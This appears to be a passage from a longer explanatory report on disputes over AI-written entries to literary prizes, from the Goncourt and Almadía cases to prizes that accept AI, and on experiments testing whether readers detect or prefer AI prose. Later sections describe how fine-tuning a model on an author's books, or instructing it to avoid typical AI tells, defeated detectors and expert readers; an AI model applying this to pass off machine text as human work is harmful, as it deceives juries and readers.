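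In September, the Academy had judged the novel to be *very largely* the product of AI, or AI-generated. Boréal's announcement reported *some* use, which might mean only that the book was AI-assisted. The files therefore support the suspicion that AI played a part, but the Academy's claim about how much still depends on detectors.

Orélien disputed the finding. "The book was written by me", he said the day after Boréal's announcement, and RTL used the quote as its headline in *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026).

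### The other publisher, the other prize and the eventual winner

Grasset had defended the novel in September and is not known to have announced that it was following Boréal. Its position may have been different, since the working versions were Boréal's evidence. Fnac is not known to have withdrawn its prize or opened a review. Its jurors had finished their work before the accusation spread, so Fnac would have had to take back an honour.

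French publishers began to look for safeguards. They discussed keeping records of how a book was written and adding contract clauses on authors' working methods, and Éditions de l'Observatoire announced a "100 per cent human" label. In the same weeks, the founders of the Prix Pascal opened a competition for novels written by AI.

RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026) reports that all eight novels on the Goncourt Academy's second list were run through the AI detector Pangram 4. The prize went to Philippe Jaenada, who then acknowledged using AI to "play with the reader", according to Euronews' *Le lauréat du prix Goncourt 2026 reconnaît avoir utilisé l'IA* (2026).

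The Academy can defend both decisions if it objects only to books written mostly by a machine. Jaenada described his use of AI as a game with the reader, while Orélien denied that a machine had written any of his sentences. But under that rule, a novel's eligibility depends on how much of its text is AI-generated, and the Academy removed Orélien's book almost a month before anyone reported having looked at his drafts.

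## Other awards, from the Akutagawa Prize to Harper's Bazaar

Rie Kudan spoke openly about using AI before Philippe Jaenada, another winner of a famous prize, did. She did so in January 2024 when she accepted the Akutagawa Prize, which The Japan Times (2024) called Japan's most important award for early-career writers. Nobody had accused her of using AI. A few other winners have also admitted using it, and these cases show how organisers behave when they don't have to rely on a detector.

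### Rie Kudan and the chatbot in her novel

Kudan, also spelled Qudan in English, won for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. Its main character, Sara Machina, is an architect commissioned to build a tower where convicted criminals will live in comfort, according to *Author Rie Qudan*, an interview from shortly before the English translation came out. The novel is set in a near future where AI is everywhere, and one character is a chatbot called AI-built, which resembles ChatGPT.

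In her acceptance speech, Kudan said that probably about 5 per cent of the text came directly from AI. The remark attracted so much attention that she corrected it. She said she had used AI-generated text only in AI-built's replies, and had modified it so that it didn't disrupt the flow. The AI-generated text "barely makes up a whole page", according to AI Business' *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel*. Yu says the book is 143 pages long, so one page would be about 0.7 per cent of it, or a seventh of Kudan's first estimate.

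Other figures still circulate. Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Author Who Won Award Using 2% ChatGPT* gives 2 per cent in its title, and The Japan Times (2025) was still reporting 5 per cent more than a year after the speech. Kudan's rewording may explain part of the difference, because counting all the chatbot's lines gives a higher figure than counting only the sentences she left as ChatGPT wrote them.

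The novel is AI-assisted by any of these figures, but the share of AI-generated text is a poor measure of ChatGPT's contribution because it leaves out ideas. Kudan told the Japanese broadcaster NHK that the novel "really started with ChatGPT" and that she had used it to conceive the story. However, the AI text appears exactly where a reader expects a chatbot's prose. Kudan used it much as another novelist might copy a real advertisement into a scene.

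The prize committee had praised the novel as "practically flawless", Smithsonian Magazine noted, and Kudan kept the award. In 2025 she published a story that was 95 per cent written by AI, and she again disclosed the percentage herself.

### Shen Yang's second prize

Kudan told the public about her use of AI after the judges had voted. At a 2023 science fiction competition in Jiangsu province, China, an organiser knew before the vote that an entrant had used AI but didn't tell the judges. The entrant was Shen Yang, a professor of journalism at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who submitted "The Land of Machine Memories". In the story, a neural engineer loses all memory of her family in a failed experiment and tries to recover it with an AI friend.

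Shen produced a draft of 43,061 characters over 66 rounds of prompting and cut it to 5,915, about 14 per cent of the original, according to China Daily's *Possible indicator of things to come* (2024). The work took three hours, according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *AI wins literary prize?*. AI also supplied the title, illustrations and pen name. Choosing what to keep took some judgement, but the story is still AI-generated because a language model wrote the sentences.

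Yu writes that the organiser invited Shen to enter and hid the experiment from the judges. At least one judge may have known, however, because Language Log also cites a Chinese newspaper report that one of them encouraged Shen to submit the story. The rules did not ban AI. The story won second prize even though, according to Locus' *AI-Generated Novel Wins Chinese Competition* (2024), the judges disagreed about its quality and at least one easily recognised the prose as machine-written.

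An association of popular science writers in one province ran the competition, which was for young people's science writing and science fiction. People have often described it as a national literary prize, but it was much easier to win than that suggests. Of roughly 200 entries, about 90 (45 per cent) received an award of some kind, and 18 (9 per cent) shared second prize. The Commonwealth prize is far harder to win. The entry was a short story, although headlines called it a novel.

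In 2023, an AI-generated story won votes from three of six judges in a competition that rewarded nearly half its entrants. This is weak evidence that such a story could have won a major prize at the time.

### AlphaPolis: the title kept, the book cancelled

In early 2024, organisers of Japan's book contests mostly agreed that AI was a long way from writing superior novels on its own, the South China Morning Post reported. In 2025, a largely AI-generated web novel won both the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice award in a Japanese contest run by AlphaPolis, which publishes manga and light novels, a popular form of short, illustrated fiction. The novel, whose long title begins *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!*, is about an overworked office employee who accidentally starts a revolution in another world.

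The author said that generative AI had produced a large majority of the text. AlphaPolis changed its guidelines on 18 November 2025 to exclude AI-generated works, and later cancelled the printed book and the manga adaptation, according to Automaton, a website that covers Japanese games and popular culture. The novel seems to have kept its awards. *AI novel that won literature contest has awards taken away* reports, despite its headline, that the novel will remain on the list of winners. The author reportedly did not take the cancellation badly.

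AlphaPolis let the novel keep its award but declined to publish it, citing a rule it had adopted only after the author entered. That timing is a good reason not to revoke the award. But a published book is the main thing a contest like this can offer most new writers, so the author still lost most of the prize under a rule that nobody could have followed at the time. A publisher is free to decide what it prints, and AlphaPolis could have declined the book without citing the new rule.

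An entrant can avoid this kind of trouble by disclosing AI use upfront. Luke Stoffel, an American author, says he used ChatGPT for grammar and "structural scaffolding" in a memoir. He says he disclosed this in the book and when he submitted it for an award from the IBPA, an association of independent publishers. The guidelines did not prohibit AI-assisted work, and the memoir won a silver medal in 2026. Yu reports that the IBPA has not publicly commented on his AI use.

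### Singapore recalls its winners

The remaining cases began with suspicion, and none of the writers is known to have admitted using AI. In 2024, Migrant Writers of Singapore, a group for migrant workers, announced eight winners of a poetry competition. On 23 September it recalled the entire list because it had found that some submissions were AI-generated. The New Paper reported in *3 submissions to poetry competition were AI-generated* that these included three of the winning poems, and called it the first such case in Singapore.

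The organisers relied partly on detectors from Scribbr and QuillBot, both of which sell writing tools. The poems were poorly suited to detectors. Poems are short, and even Pangram wrongly flags them far more often than prose. Many migrant workers also write in a second language, and some may translate their poems with software, which can make their own work look machine-written.

Three flags among eight winners are stronger evidence if the detectors rarely flag human poems like these, but nobody has published that false positive rate. If the detectors wrongly flagged one human poem in twenty, they would flag three or more out of eight less than 1 per cent of the time. If they wrongly flagged one in five, that would happen about 20 per cent of the time. The group promised a thorough investigation "with our participants", so it may well have had better evidence than the scores.

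Recalling the whole list also took the result away from five poets nobody had accused. Poetry.com, which runs monthly contests, replaced only the winners it objected to. It concluded that the original winners for November and December 2024 had written their poems "with assistance" from AI, and redistributed the prizes. That phrase could cover anything from one suggested rhyme to a complete poem, so the two writers may have used AI to very different extents.

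### *Harper's Bazaar*: a score and no reply

The British edition of *Harper's Bazaar* holds a yearly short story competition that is smaller than the Commonwealth prize. In 2023 it attracted hundreds of entries, and a novelist, a publisher, a literary agent and three of the magazine's editors chose the winner after lunch at Claridge's, a London hotel (Harper's Bazaar, *Short & sharp*, 2023).

The 2026 panel also had six members, including the novelist Ruth Ozeki, who has won the Women's Prize. It chose "Back and Forth", and the prize was two nights at a hotel on the island that inspired Agatha Christie's *And Then There Were None*. Soon after the magazine posted the story in June, readers noted that Pangram rated it 100 per cent AI-generated, according to a newsletter by the critic Jan Harayda. Harayda (2026) had seen no comment from any of the judges by 7 July. Neither the magazine nor the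 author is known to have replied to the accusation since, and there is no sign of a review.

The public evidence is therefore a detector's score and some readers' suspicions. "The Serpent in the Grove" received the same score, but its author was able to show his drafts to the Commonwealth Foundation, which then confirmed his award. As far as anyone outside the magazine knows, "Back and Forth" has had no comparable review. Its author's silence is not an admission, especially since a writer has little to gain by disputing a detector's score. *Harper's Bazaar* could still ask for drafts, which would take far less work than the month-long forensic review at the Caine Prize.

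### A Peruvian novel and a strict ban

In October 2026, a similar dispute arose in Spanish-language fiction, over a much larger prize. Almadía, a Mexican publisher, had created a €20,000 prize for short novels that included publication in five countries. The first contest drew 2,204 manuscripts from 22 countries, according to Cuarto Poder's *Silva Rojas gana premio Almadía*. The winner was *Donde el agua trabaja* ("Where the Water Works") by David Silva Rojas, a Peruvian lawyer. It follows a young woman who leaves her town to pick grapes in Ica, the region where Silva Rojas was born.

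Three well-known novelists, Cristina Rivera Garza, Selva Almada and Mónica Ojeda, formed the jury. They praised the novel's silences and compared its short sentences to water dripping from irrigation pipes in a vineyard. The prose is plain, with hardly any subordinate clauses, so the argument often made by critics of detectors, that they mistake ornate writing for AI-generated text, doesn't fit this book well.

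On 23 October, the day Silva Rojas was due to present the book in Spain, the newspaper *El País* reported that Pangram attributed 99 per cent of it to AI. According to Grupo de Diarios América's *Polémica por otra novela premiada por un prestigioso jurado* (2026), the software also attributed 97 per cent of his answers in a magazine interview to AI, but classed the interviewer's text as human. *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026), an essay in the American magazine *The Point*, reports results of 80 per cent for Silva Rojas's essay about how he wrote the book and 84 per cent for the Instagram post in which he denied using AI.

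These extra results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Pangram would flag all four texts if Silva Rojas used a chatbot for everything he published, but also if it misjudged his natural style. Testing something he wrote before ChatGPT came out would help to separate the two explanations, as Simbarashe Kundizeza's 2021 story did to some extent in the Caine case. If he gave the interview aloud and the magazine transcribed his words, Pangram was almost certainly wrong about them. If he answered in writing, he could have had a chatbot polish the answers without using one for the novel.

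Silva Rojas denied the charge. In El Comercio's *David Silva Rojas, autor de “Donde el agua trabaja* (2026), he said "I conceived this novel" and explained that it grew out of research into the working conditions of farm labourers in Ica. Aguillón's *David Silva Rojas niega uso de IA en sus obras* (2026) reports that he also offered evidence and that Almadía agreed to examine his manuscripts.

His denial had to cover more than the Commonwealth writers' denials did, because Almadía's rules were unusually strict. By entering, a writer declared that no part of the work had been written with AI tools. Silva Rojas repeated that assurance in his contract and in person. Marta, the invented writer with the ferry story, could probably have made this declaration honestly if she had taken only the ferry's name from a chatbot, but not if she had accepted its rewording of one sentence in ten.

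Almadía suspended a tour of four Spanish cities while it investigated. It confirmed the award on 6 November, five days before the Caine trustees announced their decision. Almadía had examined the author's working materials and consulted technologists, lawyers and linguistic experts, but La Nación's *El escándalo que mueve la literatura en español* points out that its statement gave no evidence or details. The Caine trustees at least published how many drafts their winner wrote and in which months. Almadía also had more money at stake than the other two organisers that confirmed a winner, because it was selling the book.

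The publisher asked *El País* to apologise, arguing that the newspaper had not always clearly distinguished suspicion from proven fact. The complaint has some merit, because *El País* published the score before anyone had examined the drafts. But the rules banned AI, and Almadía began its review only after the article appeared.

Some Spanish-language writers responded by testing the detector. The Chilean novelist Francisco Ortega said that Pangram had rated three of his own texts, from 1992, 2006 and 2011, as more than 85 per cent AI, according to Grupo de Diarios América's *¿Son fiables los detectores de IA?* (2026). That would be a serious failure, so someone should repeat the test. Tipismana Urbano found that widely shared screenshots used as evidence against Pangram, in which a detector flagged the first page of *Frankenstein*, came from a different program, TextGuard.

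Tipismana Urbano, a Peruvian writer whose family comes from the two regions in the novel, thinks it is a bad book and finds it hard to believe that Silva Rojas wrote it without AI. *Donde la IA trabaja* (Marco, 2026), published in the Mexican magazine *Letras Libres* on 25 November, reported that a stylometric analysis, Pangram and the open-source detector Binoculars all pointed to AI.

The three tools work differently, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among three similar detectors would be. But Binoculars relies on how predictable the words are, and very plain prose tends to be predictable whoever writes it, so Binoculars may be less reliable for this novel than for most.

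Almadía's decision adds a fifth work to the four that Pangram flagged and organisers then confirmed in 2026. This makes the detector's reported error rate even harder to reconcile with the reviews. Almadía could help resolve the conflict by letting an outside specialist compare Silva Rojas's drafts with the printed book.

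## The Hoshi Shinichi Award and the Prix Pascal: prizes that accept AI

Almadía banned AI but still faced a dispute over its first winner. Nabeel Qureshi, who accused the Commonwealth and *Harper's Bazaar* prize winners of using AI, thinks organisers should either check entries with Pangram or change their rules on AI writing, according to a post reproduced on Backlist. A few prizes already accept AI. The best known is Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Award. In October 2026, three French entrepreneurs launched the Prix Pascal for fiction co-written with AI.

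The novelist Ran Satomi, who judges a Kanazawa University prize for young writers, wrote in *Fiction Division: Comments* (2025) that very few Japanese prizes seemed to allow generative AI. The Kanazawa prize had no rule on it, so he considered AI-assisted entries a grey area. He admitted that judges could not catch every cheat and said he relied on the entrants' good faith.

### A prize open to non-humans

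The newspaper company Nikkei founded the Hoshi award in 2013 for short stories that show scientific imagination. It is named after Shinichi Hoshi, who wrote more than 1,000 works of science fiction, most of them very short. According to the *Mail & Guardian*'s *If Dan Brown can write, so can robots* (2014), Hoshi's daughter Marina Hoshi Whyte said that the prize would take entries from computers and "from other nonhumans, such as space aliens and animals". Dentsu-ho's *AI Novel Creation Project Reports on Submission* (2016) describes a research project that entered an AI-generated story for the award. The project's leader, Hitoshi Matsubara, was one of the six final judges ten years later.

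Nikkei's guidelines for the 13th award, which it presented in 2026, still allow non-human entrants if they have a guardian or agent the organisers can contact. A story in the general division may have up to 10,000 Japanese characters, perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 words in English. Each person may enter only one story, a limit that matters more when a chatbot can produce dozens in a day. Nikkei may withdraw an award over a copyright infringement, even an unintentional one. People who use a language model are particularly at risk because they cannot easily tell whether it has reproduced someone else's sentences.

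The guidelines refer entrants who use generative AI to separate conditions on the award's website. Nikkei evidently collects information about AI use, because it publishes a count and says how many winners used AI. The judges receive no personal information about entrants, but the guidelines don't say whether they learn how a story was written. In 2014 the plan was to tell the judges who or what had written the stories only after they chose a winner.

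### Almost a quarter of the entries

The 13th award drew 2,107 entries, up from 1,657 the year before, according to Nikkei's *Shamizui wins the Hoshi Shinichi Award Grand Prix* (2026). Nikkei counted 491 of them as partly created by AI, up from 93, which raised their share from 5.6 to 23.3 per cent. Other entries rose only from 1,564 to 1,616. Most of the growth came from stories made partly with AI, although some of the writers may have entered before and only now started using a chatbot or disclosing that they use one. Dentsu-ho's *The 6th Nikkei "Hoshi Shinichi Award" Ceremony* (2019) reports a higher total of 2,489 entries, well before ChatGPT was released.

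Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI, including the winner of the Grand Prix, which is worth a million yen. Only 23 per cent of the entries were made partly with AI. These stories seem to have won about ten times as often as the others (3 of 491, against 1 of 1,616), but the figures don't show that using AI improves a writer's chances.

The entry figures include the junior division, whose entrants could not win any of those four awards, and Nikkei's announcement does not give separate totals. If 700 of the entries were from juniors and none of those had used AI, the share of general-division entries that used AI would be 35 per cent (491 of 1,407). Four winners is also a very small sample. If using AI made no difference to the chance of winning, three or more of the four winners would be AI users about 4 per cent of the time with an AI share of 23 per cent, and about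 13 per cent of the time with a share of 35 per cent.

Entrants who use AI may also differ from those who don't. The award looks for ideas rooted in science, and an engineer who follows new technology may be more likely to have such ideas and to try a chatbot. Some losing authors may have used AI without saying so, which would make the true share of entries written with AI higher than the declared share.

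Kamome Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks, and one of them won an Excellence Award in 2022, the first Hoshi prize for an AI-assisted story. According to Yu, Ashizawa wrote most of the winning story personally, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Deepens Over Japan ChatGPT Literature Award Win* reported in 2023 that the award led some people to call for a ban on AI entries. Nikkei kept the prize open to them.

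### A name, a choice and a draft

Nikkei's count treats every use of AI alike. Yu describes how the three winners of 2026 used it:

| Story and author | Award | What AI contributed | What the author did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Genome Tower", Shamizui | Grand Prix | Apparently only the name of a fictional disease | Apparently everything else |
| "Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.", En Shijima | Excellence Award | Probably much more, but the extent is unclear | Described the work as "choosing" more than "writing" |
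| "Erinnerung", Rino Takinouchi | Excellence Award | ChatGPT produced the initial material | Corrected pronouns, dated phrases and faulty logic; changed the title and ending; added material on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 |

"Genome Tower" is clearly AI-assisted. It is a letter in which a virus researcher tells a former teacher about trying to save a beloved wife with a drug that wipes out all viruses. The name of a disease is a very small part of the story, like the name of Marta's ferry, and can hardly explain the Grand Prix. Without this story, AI users would have won two of the four awards.

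"Erinnerung" is closer to the chatbot draft that Marta repaired and may count as AI-generated. Shijima's remark is harder to interpret because it could mean choosing between ten plots and then writing the story, or choosing between ten finished versions of each paragraph, which is very different.

The label can be even less informative. Toh Katagiri's "The Last Painter" won an Excellence Award in 2025, and the organisers classed it as AI-assisted without saying exactly how AI was used. According to Yu, another finalist recalls Katagiri mentioning having written every sentence personally. The label and Katagiri's account could both be true if AI supplied only ideas, but a reader who saw only the label might think a chatbot wrote the story.

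Kumamoto University Library's entry rules for its 16th Tokogen literary prize (2023) let students use AI to develop their ideas but exclude any story that generative AI has edited or proofread. The Hoshi award allows both, though a story might count as made partly with AI if even one name in it came from AI.

### Awards for openly computer-made work

Electronic literature, which is written for or with computers, has a longer tradition of disclosure. The artist usually explains the program because readers are meant to judge it as part of the work. In 2020 the Electronic Literature Organization gave its Robert Coover Award to Karen Ann Donnachie and Andy Simionato for a machine that finds short poems in printed books and erases the words around them. The 2022 award went to *ReRites*, twelve books of poetry that David Jhave Johnston selected and edited from the output of a neural network. Sasha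 Stiles won a Lumen Prize in 2025 for a system that writes a new poem each time someone refreshes it.

Books openly written by computer have also won ordinary literary prizes. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,108 Slovak works and lightly edited the poems it produced. Yu writes that their collection, published under the name Liza Gennart, won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original book of poetry in 2021.

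A contest at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had perhaps the most useful rule for organisers of story prizes. It accepted stories by people, machines or both together, and required all entrants to document how they had worked, so a request for documentation did not imply suspicion. The 2024 winner, Ruei-Jie Chang, used ChatGPT for the initial idea and Claude to organise and translate a draft in Mandarin and English, then revised the result.

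### The Prix Pascal

On 21 October 2026, the day Les Éditions du Boréal broke with Thélyson Orélien, three technology entrepreneurs announced what they called the first literary prize for books written with AI. The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books 'written with AI'* (2026) names them as Philippe Rodriguez, Albin Serviant and Gilles Mentre. They may have been planning the prize before the Orélien affair, since the prize's website has blog posts dated late August and early September.

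The Prix Pascal's claim to be the first prize reserved for works made with AI holds only if it is limited to whole books. *When AI Magic Meets Creative Writing* (2026), a conference talk abstract, describes a Japanese prize from 2022 for short pieces and poems written with a program called AI Noberisuto. The Hoshi award has accepted machine entries for even longer, but it judges them alongside human ones.

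Anyone may enter an unpublished work of fiction in French, regardless of nationality or experience and without a publisher. Even a company may enter. The Prix Pascal website (2026) asks for three things:

1. **The seed.** This is a pitch of about two pages, or just a word, a sentence or a number. The organisers will publish the winner's seed if the author agrees.
2. **The manuscript.** It should have 300,000 characters, roughly 50,000 words, and carry no author's name. The News International's *AI-written books can now win a literary prize* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*, gives a wider range of 10,000 to 50,000 words.
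3. **The technical file.** The author declares which language model they used and gives the agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with a model) or the prompt. The jury sees this information, but no choice of tool disqualifies an entry.

Entries were open for six weeks, from 20 October to 30 November. Someone who started a 50,000-word book on the first day would have had to write about 1,200 words a day, which is much easier for a chatbot than for a novelist. The jury was to choose ten finalists by the end of November, which left almost no time to read after the deadline. Ten manuscripts of that length alone total half a million words. The award was due in early December according to the website, but the founders told the news agency AFP that it would be in mid-December.

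When the prize launched, it had no jury and had not announced any prize money. The organisers promise in one place on the website that the winner will be published, but elsewhere they say only that they will work towards publication. They planned to name five jurors in early November. As of early December, they were not known to have announced any jurors, finalists or winner.

It is also unclear what the jury should reward. According to the website, the jury judges only the quality of the work. But the founders say in the Prix Pascal manifesto that a winning book must be useful, sound an alarm or help solve an ecological, social or ethical problem. They also want a new method, described precisely enough for another author to reuse and change it. A moving family novel written from a simple prompt might meet the website's standard but not the manifesto's. The jury could also choose a book with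 a clever method over a better book.

The founders argue that the prize will open literature to people whose schooling, illness or disability has kept them from writing. They also hope to measure how AI literature develops by judging entries on the same criteria every year. The measurement would be rough, since the entrants will change each year as well as the models. If the organisers published all the technical files and manuscripts, with the authors' consent, researchers could learn much more than from a list of winners.

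### What disclosure settles

If writers disclose their use of AI before the vote and the rules allow it, nobody can fairly accuse them of hiding it, and the organisers don't have to decide months later whether to withdraw an award. Nikkei was able to announce, without starting a forensic review, that three winners had used AI. Blick's *Le Prix Pascal, premier concours de littérature par IA, est lancé* (2026) reports that Orélien told the newspaper *Libération* he had used AI only for research for his novel. If he had declared this when the novel was longlisted, the dispute might have been only about how much AI had contributed.

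That question remains even at a prize that allows AI. Marta could submit the chatbot's complete draft and declare that it supplied only the name of the ferry. She would have less reason to lie than at a prize that bans AI, but she might still expect more credit if people thought she had written the sentences. To check her declaration, an organiser would need her drafts or chat history, the same kind of evidence the Caine trustees collected.

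At the Prix Pascal, an entrant might instead pretend to have used AI. A novelist with a rejected manuscript could name a model, invent a prompt and enter the book as a collaboration. The jury could not expose this by running the prompt, because a language model usually writes something different each time. A saved conversation would be better evidence, but the website's description of the technical file mentions only the model and the agents or prompt.

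An organiser who allows some AI use also has to decide how much is too much. United Arab Emirates University requires applicants for its arts award to disclose AI use at every stage and accepts AI only as support. The panel may ask for more details and disqualify work that relies substantially on AI output without a clear creative contribution from the applicant. Even with disclosure, two panels could reach different verdicts on the same work.

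Allowing any amount of AI avoids that decision but does not settle what the prize rewards. A Hoshi judge can reward a scientific idea regardless of who or what wrote the sentences. The founders of the Prix Pascal similarly say in their manifesto that the jury should judge a novel's conception, because what a machine can write changes every year, while the author remains responsible for his or her decisions. But a chatbot can also supply the conception, as ChatGPT did in part for Rie Kudan and for Chang. The seed that the Prix Pascal asks for could show what the author had in mind before the model began to write, but only if the author wrote the seed first and without help, and the website's description does not require either.

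A separate competition that accepts AI also does little to protect prizes meant only for human writing. Someone willing to pass off a chatbot's novel as their own has far more to gain from the Goncourt than from a new prize whose jury and prize money are still unknown.

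## Experiments: can readers tell, and which prose do they prefer?

Goncourt jurors might reject a chatbot's novel because they recognise machine prose or because they like it less than the other books. People arguing about the 2026 prizes have often treated these two reasons as the same thing. Ethan Mollick compared the Commonwealth award to a Turing test, but the judges had only shown that they liked one of the stories, and nobody had asked them to guess who or what wrote them.

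Researchers have separately tested whether readers can recognise machine-written prose, whether they prefer it, and whether being told that a machine wrote it changes their opinion. These are separate questions because a reader can enjoy a machine-written story whether or not they recognise it as one, and may think less of it after hearing that a machine wrote it. Most of the tests used passages far shorter than a prize story.

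### Can people recognise AI prose?

Most people do little better than chance at telling AI writing from human writing, but a few are very good at it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found readers of both kinds. They collected 150 non-fiction articles, each under 1,000 words, from eight American publications, and had language models write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Freelancers read the articles in batches of 60, half human and half AI, and explained each verdict in a paragraph.

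Four of the readers never used chatbots or didn't use them for writing. In the first batch they caught 57 per cent of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, yet on average they rated their certainty at 4 out of 5. Five others, who often used chatbots for writing and editing, caught 93 per cent of the AI articles in that batch and wrongly flagged 3 or 4 per cent of the human ones. Over all five batches, the majority vote of these five was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. Of the detectors tested, only Pangram did about as well.

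Not all frequent users of ChatGPT were good detectors, though the study's title suggests that frequent use is enough. One expert had excelled in a pilot. The researchers then tested ten more people who used chatbots a lot and had worked as editors or writers, and only four passed the screening. The first batch of articles was part of that screening, so the later batches are a fairer test. They included articles by newer models and articles that a model had disguised, and the experts' majority vote was still right on 239 of 240.

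Individual experts were much less reliable than the vote. One wrongly flagged 18 of the 150 human articles. Another caught nearly all the AI articles from other models, but only 5 of the 30 written by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote with instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The vote made up for these mistakes because the experts looked for different things. For example, only one noticed that chatbots kept naming people Emily or Sarah.

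On average, an expert working alone caught 87 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6 per cent of the human ones. If 5 per cent of the stories in a competition were AI-generated, a story flagged by such a reader would have only about a 45 per cent chance of being one of them. A critic who claims on social media that a winning story is AI-generated is also a single reader, usually one whose accuracy nobody has tested, so the claim is a good reason to investigate the story but not enough to conclude that AI wrote it.

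These results are for journalism. In a small pilot with 30 human stories from a Reddit forum and 30 AI counterparts, the inexperienced readers identified 62.5 per cent of the AI stories. But the human stories were full of slang, capitals and abbreviations that the AI stories lacked, and few stories entered for literary prizes are written that way.

Scroll.in reported that Jenna Russell, the study's first author, was working at Pangram by the time of the Commonwealth dispute. The study came out more than a year earlier, but Pangram and GPTZero had given the researchers free use of their detectors. This calls for some caution about the comparison with software, though it hardly affects the findings on how well human readers did.

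Larger experiments confirm that ordinary readers struggle to recognize AI writing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably tell news articles by six language models from human ones, even when the model was small and freely available. Chatbots have become better at the task than most people. According to *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Fable 5.2 can readily tell from a single text which company's model wrote it.

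For poetry, the finding predates the current models. A 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, cited in *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), found that readers could not distinguish AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably. Readers also mistook AI work for human work more often than the reverse, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026). The preference and the mistakes may be connected, because someone who expects a machine to write badly will probably attribute the poem they like better to a person, and will be wrong whenever they prefer the machine's.

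### Which prose do they prefer?

The most detailed experiment on preference pitted trained writers against chatbots. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the American graduate degree in creative writing. The experiment went as follows:

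1. The researchers chose 50 admired authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Tony Tulathimutte, and a passage by each.
2. For each author, three of the writers produced an excerpt of up to 450 words in that author's style. They had 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen. They could take as long as they liked and earned $75 per excerpt.
3. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three chatbot models from 2024, wrote excerpts from the same instructions.
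4. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further on a chosen set of texts, in this case the author's complete books. They left out the passage that the model would have to imitate.
5. Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In other comparisons they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that was closer to its style.

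The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Three experts and about twenty general readers judged each pair, which gave 10,920 judgements.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the preferences behind them. It compares the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt with the odds that they chose the human one. Readers had to pick one of the two, so this works out as a square:

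odds ratio = (share choosing AI ÷ share choosing human)²

If 58 per cent of choices go to the AI excerpt, for example, the odds ratio is (58 ÷ 42)², or about 1.9. The table converts the published ratios into the approximate share of choices that went to AI, with the ratios in brackets.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
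| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers | Better written | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

Trained writers clearly preferred human prose when the models had only a prompt. After the models were fine-tuned, these writers preferred the AI prose, slightly for quality and strongly for style. General readers already thought the prompted models wrote better than the humans, and their preference grew after fine-tuning.

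Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report higher figures for the same 28 experts: 82.7 per cent for human writing against prompted models, and 62 per cent for AI writing after the models were fine-tuned. They probably counted the majority verdict on each pair, which makes a moderate preference look stronger.

General readers mostly praised excerpts for being clear and easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and the imagery. General readers also agreed with each other less about the quality of the prompted excerpts. They scored 0.08, against 0.41 for the writers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their preference for AI is therefore an average over people who mostly disagreed. A jury of novelists probably reads more like the trained writers, which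 makes the change after fine-tuning the most worrying result for a prize.

Fine-tuning also hid the AI text from the detector Pangram, which flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. That 3 per cent was one excerpt out of 30, and Pangram has since replaced the version tested. But the drop has a plausible explanation. Trained writers tended to reject the prompted excerpts that Pangram scored as most AI-like, partly because of their clichés. Training on one author's books removed much of what Pangram had detected and the writers had disliked. If fine-tuning also works against current detectors, they will mostly catch people who use an ordinary chatbot and miss those who fine-tune a model.

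Fine-tuning adds little trouble or expense. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The trained writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Most of the $81 is for training. Generating 100,000 words costs only about $3, so a 3,000-word story from a model that is already trained would cost around nine cents. These figures exclude the human work of making the raw text publishable.

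The comparison was not entirely fair to the writers. They had 20 excerpts to learn a style from, whereas the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published. They were also imitating someone else, which most of them had not trained to do. Both sides received a detailed account of the events, so the experiment compared the quality of their sentences but not their ability to invent a story.

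Even a close friend can fail to recognise a writer's style. Vauhini Vara, who later reported on the Caine Prize winner, persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete with a model. The novelist Karan Mahajan, who has known her and her work for decades, could not tell her writing from the model's, according to Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan* (2026). This test involved only one reader and one writer, but it suggests being cautious about claims that a story doesn't sound like its author.

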